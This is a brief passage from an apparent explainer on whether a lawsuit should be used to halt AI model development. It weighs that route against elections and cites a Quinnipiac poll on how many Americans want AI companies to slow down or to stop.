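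A lawsuit lets people challenge a decision they had no part in, without waiting for an election. But it would let a court in one state settle a question that affects everyone. A complete halt would also go further than most Americans want. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the models' safety.
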